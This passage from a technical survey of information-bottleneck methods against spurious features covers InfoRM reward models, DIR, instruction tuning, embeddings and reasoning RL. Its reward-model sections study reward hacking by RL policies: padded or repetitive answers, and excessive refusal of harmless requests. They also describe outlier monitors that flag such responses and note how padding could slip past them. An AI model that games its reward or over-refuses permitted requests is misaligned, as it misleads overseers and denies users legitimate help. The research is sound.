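| Ensemble of reward models | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
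| Weight-averaged reward models | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

The researchers compared InfoRM with each baseline at that baseline's best setting, so poor tuning of the baselines doesn't explain InfoRM's wins. But the standard reward model without a KL penalty is a weak baseline. InfoRM beat it by about the same margin as it beat the policy with no reinforcement learning, which suggests that optimizing the standard model's score had achieved little.

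Only the AlpacaFarm column uses prompts from outside the training source, and InfoRM's lead is smallest there. Against weight-averaged reward models, which average the parameters of several separately trained models, InfoRM won 30.3% of comparisons and lost 29.2%. Combining the two methods worked better than weight averaging alone, winning 37.9% and losing 21.1% on the same prompts. If the bottleneck mainly helped by removing features that fail under distribution shift, we would expect its lead to grow on unfamiliar prompts.

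A win rate also doesn't show why one response is better. GPT-4 might prefer a response because it is shorter, more accurate or less evasive, and any method that stabilizes reinforcement learning could produce these improvements. Miao and colleagues also note that the win rates depend on the wording of the instructions to GPT-4.

The reward model's own accuracy is more relevant to the question. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared InfoRM with standard reward models built on four language models. The table shows the change in accuracy from adding the bottleneck, in percentage points.

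| Test | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful, same source as training | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Harmless, same source as training | +0.4 | +2.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| RewardBench | +3.8 | +2.2 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| HelpSteer | +2.6 | +3.0 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| TruthfulQA | +6.2 | +1.4 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| RM-Bench | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

The bottleneck made little difference on data similar to the training set, apart from one gain of 2.4 points, but it raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons on other data. This pattern would appear whether the model had dropped some spurious features or had only overfitted less. RM-Bench is the most relevant of the four benchmarks because it was designed to test whether reward models detect subtle errors and ignore differences in style. The gains there were the smallest, averaging 0.7 points.

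### Shorter answers and fewer refusals

In an appendix, Miao and colleagues measured the average length of the policy's responses at different stages of reinforcement learning on a dozen datasets. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model, and the researchers take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. The shorter responses also make the win rates more convincing, because if GPT-4 shares the human tendency to favor longer answers, that tendency worked against InfoRM.

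But the length of the policy's responses is only indirect evidence about the reward model, because a policy that changes less during training, for whatever reason, also stays closer to its original length. The appendix does not include a direct test, which would add redundant sentences to a fixed set of responses and measure how much the score rises with and without the bottleneck. This is similar to recoloring a digit while keeping its shape, except that padding makes a response slightly worse. The score should therefore fall slightly, and any rise would show that the reward model favors length.

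The second example is excessive caution. In data about harmful requests, annotators often prefer the response that refuses, so refusal wording predicts the label. The core feature is whether the request is harmful, and a policy that optimizes for refusal wording instead also refuses harmless requests. Miao and colleagues observed far fewer such refusals with InfoRM, but they support this with selected examples instead of a count.

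### Hacked responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues also used the code to monitor for reward hacking. They gave GPT-4 a list of typical symptoms (excessive caution, answers that miss the user's intent, and long repetitive text) and asked it to flag hacked responses. When they plotted the codes, most flagged responses lay far from the model's responses before reinforcement learning. This held on 16 datasets and at every setting of β and K they tried.

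Their **Cluster Separation Index** (CSI) turns the observation into a number.

1. Encode responses from before and after reinforcement learning with InfoRM.
2. Group the later responses into clusters.
3. Measure the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest earlier response.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results.

For example, 1,000 responses in a single cluster at a distance of 0.1 give a CSI of 100. If 100 of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 5, the CSI rises to 900 × 0.1 + 100 × 5 = 590. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the CSI of a policy trained with a standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The researchers propose stopping training automatically when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. They acknowledge that the monitor reacts somewhat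 late and requires running the policy on test prompts.

The index can monitor a policy trained with any reward model, but it must be computed from InfoRM's codes, because many outliers in the hidden states of a standard reward model were ordinary responses. Compression thus made unusual responses easier to recognize.

The outliers don't show that the code has lost its spurious features, however. Hacked responses can stand out only if the code retains some trace of what distinguishes them from ordinary ones. That trace may be harmless, because repetitive or evasive text is bad by any standard and the code may just record that these responses are poor, which is a core feature. The monitor could also miss hacked responses if the encoder had merged length with quality. A padded response and a better one could then have the same code, and no measure of distance would separate them.

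The low CSI of policies trained with InfoRM is weaker evidence of reduced reward hacking than it looks, because the training reward and CSI are both computed from the same latent code. GPT-4's judgments are a more independent check, and GPT-4 also flagged reward hacking less often with InfoRM.

### Penalizing outliers during reinforcement learning

The 2025 paper replaces the CSI with a measure that is simple enough to include in training. The **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a code z lies from the average code μ of the original responses, relative to how much those responses vary in each direction:

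D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where Σ is their covariance matrix. In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the original codes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a code of 2 is at distance 4. In a comparison on one dataset, this distance separated hacked responses clearly from the others, while the ordinary Euclidean distance, which the CSI uses, left a heavy overlap.

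Miao and colleagues then trained the policy to maximize

s(x) − γ D(z).

Suppose a hacked response would raise the score from 3 to 5 but move the code from distance 1 to distance 4. With γ = 1, the total falls from 2 to 1, so training does not favor the hacked response. The monitoring metric is the share of responses at distances that fewer than 1% of the original responses should reach. With a standard reward model, this share stays low early in training and then rises sharply.

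The new experiments are also harder than the old ones. They use equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and the paper describes harmlessness prompts as more prone to reward hacking. It repeats the 2024 dialogue results, with almost identical numbers, as a "low hacking-risk" setting with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. In the harder setting, the bottleneck alone is no longer enough. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses against a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

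| Language model | InfoRM, helpful | InfoRM, harmless | InfoRM with outlier penalty, harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

InfoRM won easily on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it lost more often than it won with two of the four language models, and the same happened on a second set of safety prompts. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some hacking remains on such prompts, where the win rate against the original model still declines late in training. With the outlier penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost with all four models.

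The remaining hacking shows that the bottleneck didn't remove every spurious feature, since a policy can raise its score with bad responses only if the score still depends on something other than quality. It left some for harmlessness, where we would expect strong ones because the form of a refusal probably predicts the label very well.

The outlier penalty addresses a different problem. It leaves the reward model unchanged and limits how far the policy can move from its original responses. The researchers prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning, which assigns lower value to responses that are rare in the reference data. This is sensible when the score is unreliable for unfamiliar responses. But the penalty would also apply to a response that is unusual because it is very good, and padding that moves the code only slightly can still increase the reward.

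### What compression removed from the representation

Neither paper from this group looks at individual features in the code. Liu and Shukla (2026), in *Compression at a Cost*, examined individual features in reward models trained on safety data. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, also used the method to build a reward model that computes its score directly from such features, so a user can see which ones contributed to it.

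Liu and Shukla trained one sparse autoencoder on the representation just before the bottleneck and another on the representation just after it, and tracked which features survived at different values of β. They report that spurious structures disappeared completely. Features relevant to safety also became weaker. On RewardBench, standard reward models had a higher average score than the bottleneck model with the best β.

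This is the most direct evidence that the bottleneck works as a filter, since it concerns features instead of win rates. But the 100% figure only covers features that someone has identified as spurious, so it misses shortcuts that nobody recognizes. Length may also still have an influence even if the sparse autoencoder finds no separate feature for it, because the encoder could have merged length with quality, and the autoencoder would then show one feature that looks like quality.

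Differences in training data probably explain why performance fell on RewardBench but rose by 1.2 to 3.8 points in the 2025 paper. Miao and colleagues trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Liu and Shukla trained on safety data, but RewardBench also tests ordinary conversation and reasoning. Features that distinguish a good explanation from a bad one hardly help to predict safety labels, so the bottleneck discards those features along with irrelevant details. Liu and Shukla describe the result as a specialized safety auditor that is worse at judging preferences in general.

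If this explanation is right, the damage should shrink as the preference data become more varied. Choosing β would still be difficult, because a penalty strong enough to remove a shortcut can also remove core features that are rare in the training data.

### Removing a named bias instead

Li and colleagues object that a general bottleneck such as InfoRM can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because nothing in its objective mentions one. Their method, DIR, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, penalizes only information about an attribute that the developer has named. With b for this attribute, such as which of the two responses is longer, the objective is to maximize

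I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ I(preference; b),

where "preference" is the reward model's prediction and λ is the weight of the penalty. The first term leads to the usual ranking loss. The second needs an upper bound, and the method computes one from the reward model's hidden states for both responses, H, in three steps that repeat for every batch.

1. A small auxiliary network q learns to predict b from H.
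2. The program compares how much probability q gives to the true attribute of each pair with how much it gives, on average, to the attributes of all pairs in the batch:

   average of ln q(bᵢ|Hᵢ) − average of ln q(bⱼ|Hᵢ).

3. The reward model lowers the ranking loss plus λ times this difference.

Suppose the longer response comes first in half the pairs, and q predicts whether it does with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The first average is −0.33, the second is −1.20, and the difference is 0.88 nats. The true mutual information between the attribute and q's prediction is only 0.37 nats, so the bound is loose. If q can only guess, the difference is zero and the penalty disappears.

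Earlier methods penalized the linear correlation between score and length, which can miss a nonlinear bias. If short, medium and long responses are equally common and score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, although length completely determines the score and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, formatting and sycophancy biases. They report that it reduced all three, improved the policy's results on several benchmarks and outperformed existing methods for removing bias.

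These experiments target named spurious features directly, which the InfoRM experiments mostly don't. But the developer has to know the bias beforehand and label every pair with it, which the bottleneck was supposed to make unnecessary. A reward model that no longer rewards length, formatting and sycophancy can still reward excessive caution.

The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The network that computes H adds no noise, so in principle H keeps all its information about which response is longer, however long training lasts. Training reduces how much of that information the auxiliary network q can extract, so the method works to the extent that q is a good stand-in for the layer that computes the score. Li and colleagues update q in every batch to keep its estimate accurate.

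If the better response is also the longer one in 70% of pairs, a reward model that always recognizes the better response makes predictions that carry 0.12 bits of information about which one is longer. Even with a perfect estimate of this information, pushing it to zero would force the model to make mistakes. Ideally, the score wouldn't depend on length among responses of equal quality, but enforcing that would require quality labels that don't themselves depend on length.

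## Generative language models

A reward model reduces a prompt and response to one number, but a generative language model has to produce hundreds of tokens, and almost any detail of the prompt may affect some of them. Even a tight bottleneck can let through the label of an NLI pair, which carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. But a good summary of a contract depends on names, dates and amounts, which can easily take hundreds of bits to encode.

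A long target also makes weak spurious features worth keeping. Suppose one bit about the prompt, such as which of two websites it came from, improves the prediction of each response token by 0.002 bits. Over 300 tokens this adds up to 0.6 bits, so an ideal bottleneck keeps the bit at any β below 0.6.

It's also unclear where to put the noise. A text classifier usually predicts from a single sentence vector, which is a natural place for a bottleneck. In most generative models, every new token attends to all the earlier ones in every layer, so a bottleneck has to cover every position or block some of the attention. The response can also reveal what the bottleneck removed from the prompt, because during training the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. If the correct response begins with "She", for example, the model can infer the person's gender from that word.

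### Spurious features in post-training data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) measured how much spurious features harm models that write text. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In some datasets, the correct responses contain an irrelevant element, such as a date. In others, the examples cover an unusually narrow range, such as arithmetic problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the correct responses, with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from good and bad responses without a separate reward model.

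Going from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy on ordinary test data. The drop was large when every correct answer in the spurious examples was "no answer", but in arithmetic, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in several cases. DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about a document. On the document datasets with irrelevant words or dates, supervised fine-tuning reached about 40 to 48% accuracy, compared with 30 to 34% for DPO and KTO.

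Shuieh and colleagues scored only correctness, so their tests measure the harm a spurious pattern causes rather than the model's reliance on it. A model that inserts a date into every answer can still answer correctly. The study also had no training set without the pattern, so its results show the effect of more contamination but not the total effect of contamination.

The date example shows a limit of the bottleneck that applies to generative models but not to classifiers. A model that adds a date to every response uses no information about the prompt to do so, which means that the date adds nothing to I(X;Z) and no value of β discourages it. A bottleneck can only act on spurious features that the model has to read from the input. One of the nine datasets has such a feature, because the answer always appears in the last 70% of the document.

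### A Gaussian bottleneck during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests and good responses. In *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2025) added a Gaussian bottleneck at this stage to LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They placed it after layer 24 of the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model. One small network outputs μ and σ² for each image token, and another does the same for each text token. The loss is the usual next-token loss plus separate KL penalties for the image and text tokens.

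They tried a standard Gaussian prior and a prior with a learned mean and variance shared by all examples. They set β to 0.1 divided by the number of dimensions, so a rate of 1 nat per dimension adds 0.1 to the loss.

The later layers don't depend on the noisy code alone. They receive the average of the original vector z and the noisy one:

ẑ = ½z + ½(μ + σε).

Oh and colleagues introduced this average because the next-token loss diverged late in training when they used only the noisy code. Training also became unstable when the noisy code had more than half the weight. They suspect that a model can't easily write a valid response from the compressed information alone, which fits the argument that generation needs much of the input.

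But the KL penalty applies only to the noisy half of the average, so the rate isn't an upper bound on how much information about the input reaches the later layers. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 in every dimension, the rate is zero, yet the later layers still receive ½z + ½ε. This is the mixing form of token noise with λ = 0.5, which lets through up to half a bit per dimension if z has a variance of 1. A token vector in this model has 4,096 dimensions, so it could still carry about 2,000 bits.

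Oh and colleagues tested the method under distribution shift by altering 90 image–question pairs in 27 ways, such as changing the brightness of the image or adding typos to the question. They also used three sets of unusual questions from real users. GPT-4o scored the responses relative to reference answers, so scores can exceed 100.

| Test data | Ordinary tuning | Bottleneck, fixed prior | Bottleneck, learned prior |
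| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered pairs | 77.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Altered images | 73.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Altered questions | 72.2 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Both altered | 62.3 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| User questions, LB-Wild | 51.6 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| User questions, LB-Wilder | 156.9 | 166.1 | 168.8 |
| User questions, WildVision | 60.0 | 59.7 | 60.4 |

The bottleneck lowered the score slightly on unaltered pairs and raised it on altered ones. With the fixed prior, altering both image and question lowered the score by 11.7 points instead of 15.5. Weight decay scored 59.5 in that test, worse than ordinary tuning. Average accuracy on four general multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed.

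Oh and colleagues chose β and the layer using only unaltered data, so the gains don't depend on seeing examples of the shift. This is an advantage over the NLI transfer tests of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who tuned on each target dataset. However, the β values that Oh and colleagues compared didn't include zero, so the extra layers or the noise itself may account for part of the improvement.

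The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation based on effective mutual information difference, a measure that compares how relevant a model's responses are to its inputs before and after a shift. Lower values mean greater robustness. They prove an upper bound on this measure that shrinks when ordinary and shifted inputs have similar representations. The bottleneck reduced the average divergence between these representations from 0.068 to about 0.05. But the measure itself fell only from 0.026 to 0.025 with the fixed prior, which gave the best scores on altered pairs. It fell further, to 0.021, with the learned prior, which improved scores on those pairs less.

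Most of these shifts don't involve spurious features. Brightness and typing errors don't predict the correct response in training, so these tests, like those on corrupted images, show resistance to disturbances. A test of object hallucination, which asks whether a certain object appears in an image, comes closer to testing reliance on spurious features because a model might answer from the wording of the question without checking the image. The bottleneck improved accuracy on this test under all nine kinds of image alteration. Oh and colleagues speculate that it discourages the model from relying on text alone, but they didn't vary how well the text predicts the answer.

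### Limiting the number of tokens

Some recent methods restrict how many tokens carry information forward, without using noise or a KL penalty. Their papers describe this restriction as an information bottleneck. The methods are meant to produce embeddings, which are vectors that a search system compares to find relevant documents.

*Learn Before Represent* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) places a few bottleneck tokens between the input and the target text. An attention mask lets the target tokens attend only to the bottleneck tokens and to earlier target tokens. The model first trains on ordinary next-token prediction. In a second stage, contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching queries and passages together, using the final bottleneck token as the embedding.

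The method greatly improved retrieval. The table shows how often the correct passage was among the top ten results for models based on Qwen2-1.5B.

| Training | Chemistry | Medicine | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then contrastive training | 44.9% | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| Bottleneck tokens, then contrastive training | 80.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The bottleneck hardly affected text generation. On medical questions, the BLEU score was 13.98, compared with 14.32 after ordinary fine-tuning.

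The mask prevents leakage because the target has no direct path to the input, but a few tokens can still hold a lot of information. Each vector in this model has 1,536 dimensions, or 24,576 bits at 16-bit precision. A passage of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes at most 3,440 bits, so one vector could in principle hold the passage seven times over. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that language models can store hundreds of tokens in a single embedding and reconstruct them completely.

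Their loss also has no term that rewards using less than the available capacity. If a spurious feature takes one bit and helps predict the target, the loss favors keeping it. The improvement in retrieval may come from training the model to gather the meaning of a text in one place, which a search embedding needs anyway, rather than from discarding information. The test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, so the results don't measure performance under a distribution shift.

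*LaME*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to embeddings of images and text. It appends to the input a fixed number of learned "reason tokens" meant to replace a written chain of reasoning. A small decoder must be able to reconstruct the answer from some of these tokens, and the average of the others must work as an embedding. Wu and colleagues state that the limited number of tokens makes an explicit rate penalty unnecessary.

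However, the final embedding comes from another token, which can attend to the original input as well as to the reason tokens, so the bottleneck doesn't limit what the embedding contains. The benchmark results, which separate familiar datasets from new ones, don't show better generalization either. All the models in the table use the same 2-billion-parameter base model.

| Method | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
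| --- | --- | --- |
| PLUME | 69.6 | 62.2 |
| Ops-MM-Embed | 71.8 | 65.6 |
| ReMatch | 72.8 | 64.7 |
| LaME | 73.1 | 64.4 |
| Think-Then-Embed | 80.5 | 67.0 |

LaME beats Ops-MM-Embed and ReMatch on familiar datasets but scores slightly below both on new ones, although neither uses reasoning tokens. Its main advantage is speed. Wu and colleagues report that it runs 60 times as fast as methods that write out their reasoning.

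### Bottleneck terms in reasoning training

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning by rewarding correct final answers. Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, treat the written reasoning r as the code between a question q and its correct answer a. With β on the compression term, their objective is to maximize

I(r;a) − β I(q;r).

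The reasoning should help to predict the answer while depending as little as possible on the details of the question. They mainly consider β = ½. They also assume that training doesn't change the overall distribution of reasoning texts, which makes H(r) a constant. Up to constants and a factor of two, they then replace the objective with an upper bound on its negative, which gives each token the loss

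2H(token | earlier tokens, q, a) − H(token | earlier tokens, q).

The second entropy is easy to compute from the model's output, but the first would require new reasoning samples from a model that has seen the correct answer. To avoid this sampling, Lei and colleagues note that the loss must lie between −H and H, where H is the second entropy. They write the loss as λH and replace λ with the negative of the token's **advantage**, A, which estimates how much better the token is than the alternatives at that point. Training therefore adds a reward proportional to A × H, which encourages uncertainty at tokens with a positive advantage and discourages it at tokens with a negative advantage.

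The derivation has a gap at this substitution. The model writes its reasoning from the question without seeing the correct answer. Given the question, knowing the answer therefore doesn't help predict the model's next token, so the two entropies are equal. Lei and colleagues use this equality in the proof of their generalization bound. The loss then reduces to H for every token, and minimizing it would only make the model more certain everywhere. The rule they use may be a good one, but it doesn't follow from the bottleneck objective. *IIB-LPO* (2026) scores whole reasoning paths with the same difference of entropies, so the same objection applies to its formula.

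Lei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DAPO. They tested it on 100 problems from the AMC and AIME competitions, with 32 attempts per problem. The table gives average accuracy over three tests at the best checkpoint.

| Algorithm | No entropy term | Same entropy bonus for all tokens | Bonus weighted by advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
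| PPO | 31.5% | 29.5% | 33.7% |
| DAPO | 40.6% | 38.1% | 42.7% |

Weighting the bonus by advantage clearly matters, because the uniform bonus made both models worse. But the gain of about two points is small for 100 problems. With DAPO, it comes almost entirely from the AIME 2024 test, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 25.4%, or about two more of the 30 problems solved.

None of the tests changes a spurious feature, such as wording that correlates with certain answers. A model could write varied reasoning and still rely on the same spurious feature in every version. The experiments therefore support a particular way of controlling randomness in training, but they don't show that the reasoning depends less on spurious features.

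### The KL penalty as a bottleneck

The KL penalty from RLHF also works in supervised fine-tuning, where it keeps the model close to its starting point, the reference model. In December 2025, a group mostly from IBM Research argued that this familiar penalty is also a bottleneck that makes a model ignore spurious features in the prompt, such as specific phrasing. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) minimize the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus

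β E[D_KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))],

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. If we treat the model's response Ŷ as the code, the VIB bound is

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ E[D_KL(π(·|x) ‖ r(·))].

Replacing the prior r with the reference model π₀ turns this bound into the KL penalty. But the VIB bound holds only if the prior is the same for every input, and the reference model's output distribution depends on the prompt. The KL penalty is therefore not an upper bound on the information the output carries about the prompt. For example, suppose the reference model answers "yes" whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase and "no" otherwise, and half the prompts contain the phrase. Before fine-tuning, π equals π₀, so the penalty is zero even though the answer carries one bit of information about the prompt.

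The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, not how much it uses the prompt. Its effect on a spurious feature therefore depends on where the feature comes from. If the fine-tuning data introduce a shortcut that the reference model doesn't use, learning it increases the penalty, which may reduce the model's reliance on it. However, learning a new core feature also increases the penalty.

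If the reference model already relies on the shortcut, the KL penalty discourages fine-tuning from removing it. For example, on an NLI pair with a negation word, the reference might give "contradiction" a probability of 90% and the correct answer 10%. A fine-tuned model that reverses these probabilities has a KL penalty of 1.76 nats, while one that keeps them has none. With β = 0.1, the penalty adds only 0.18 to the loss, while the reversal lowers the cross-entropy by 2.2, so a counterexample in the training data can still correct the model. Without counterexamples, the penalty makes the model more likely to keep the shortcut.

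The penalty would give a valid bound for a specific feature if the reference model received the prompt with that feature removed, while the model in training received the original. The average KL divergence would then be an upper bound on the information the response carries about the feature beyond what the edited prompt contains. But someone has to identify and remove the feature, and the reference model may still infer it from the rest of the prompt.

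Riemer and colleagues tested the ordinary penalty on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples of one of five tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines. The table gives averages over tasks and model sizes, and excludes their runs with replay of general web text.

| KL weight β | Loss on general benchmarks, in points | Gain on the new task, in points |
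| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The penalty is very effective against forgetting. Riemer and colleagues link the slightly larger gain at β = 0.001 to the bottleneck argument. But the difference is only 0.2 points, and the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, so a shortcut would have helped on the test set too. Any mild regularizer could produce the same improvement.

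### Compressing the weight update

Compression can also act on the weight changes from fine-tuning instead of the model's internal representations. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition to split each weight update into a sum of simple components, ordered by size. They keep only the largest components and add them back to the original weights, without further training.

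They tested this on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four classification datasets with natural shortcuts. In CivilComments, for example, mentions of certain identity groups often accompany the label "toxic". They measured the **group gap**, the difference in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails. According to the abstract, the gap on CivilComments became up to five times smaller with less than 2 points of accuracy lost. However, the largest reduction in the detailed results under that limit is 68%, which makes the gap about three times smaller. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reduction ranged from 23% to 68%.

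On CivilComments, keeping the smallest components or a random selection instead worked much less well, as did LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts the update to a few components from the start. Sun and Troitskii therefore propose that ordinary fine-tuning stores the task mostly in the large components and the shortcut mostly in the small ones.

Another explanation is that deleting most of the update moves the model back toward its original state. The best results kept only 5 to 20% of the components, and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also built a case where only the return toward the original model could help, by adding a marker to every negative movie review and none of the positive ones. As they deleted more of the update, accuracy on balanced data rose from about 51% to 87%, because the original model could already judge reviews and had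 never seen the marker. Like the KL penalty, a return to the original model can't remove a shortcut that the original model already had.

The method can truncate the update without group labels, but choosing the cutoff with the smallest gap requires them. The tests cover only classification, so we don't know whether the method works for longer responses.

### Averaging over edited inputs

When the spurious feature is known, a user can remove its influence without changing the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input with every possible value of the feature, then average the first model's predictions over these versions.

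Suppose a model classifies biographies by whether they describe a surgeon or a nurse. The two jobs are equally common in the training data, but 80% of the surgeons are men and 80% of the nurses are women. If the job description alone gives a 90% probability of "surgeon", the model predicts 97% when the biography uses male pronouns and 69% when it uses female pronouns. The plain average of these two predictions is 83% whichever version the user started with, so gender no longer affects the result.

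The averaged prediction is too cautious, since the correct probability is 90%. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, predictions averaged with fixed weights still rank examples as well as the best possible predictor that ignores the feature. They also derive the weights that recover the correct probability. In the example, these are 74% for the male version and 26% for the female one, which are the proportions of men and women among people with that job description in the training data. Their method estimates the weights from the probability the language model assigns to each edited text, and uses equal weights when diagnostic tests suggest the estimate is unreliable.

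On two text classification benchmarks and six language models, this method did better than other corrections applied at test time. In many cases, it did almost as well as fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Unlike a bottleneck, it works even when the shortcut is the strongest predictor in training, because the second model changes the feature directly.

The editor must be able to change the spurious feature without changing the core feature. It can usually do this with pronouns in a biography, but it can't with negation in an NLI hypothesis, so averaging over versions with and without "not" would mix the answers to two different questions.

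### Pretraining and large developers

None of these studies documents a VIB in pretraining or in a model that a large developer has released. Lei and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Yu that compresses representations during pretraining, but it minimizes a matrix-based measure of entropy rather than using a VIB. Industry researchers have worked on fine-tuning, with co-authors from ByteDance on the reasoning method and from Kuaishou on LaME, but neither method has the noisy code and KL penalty of a VIB. Oh and colleagues' method has both, and they also applied it to a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, but they all work at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.
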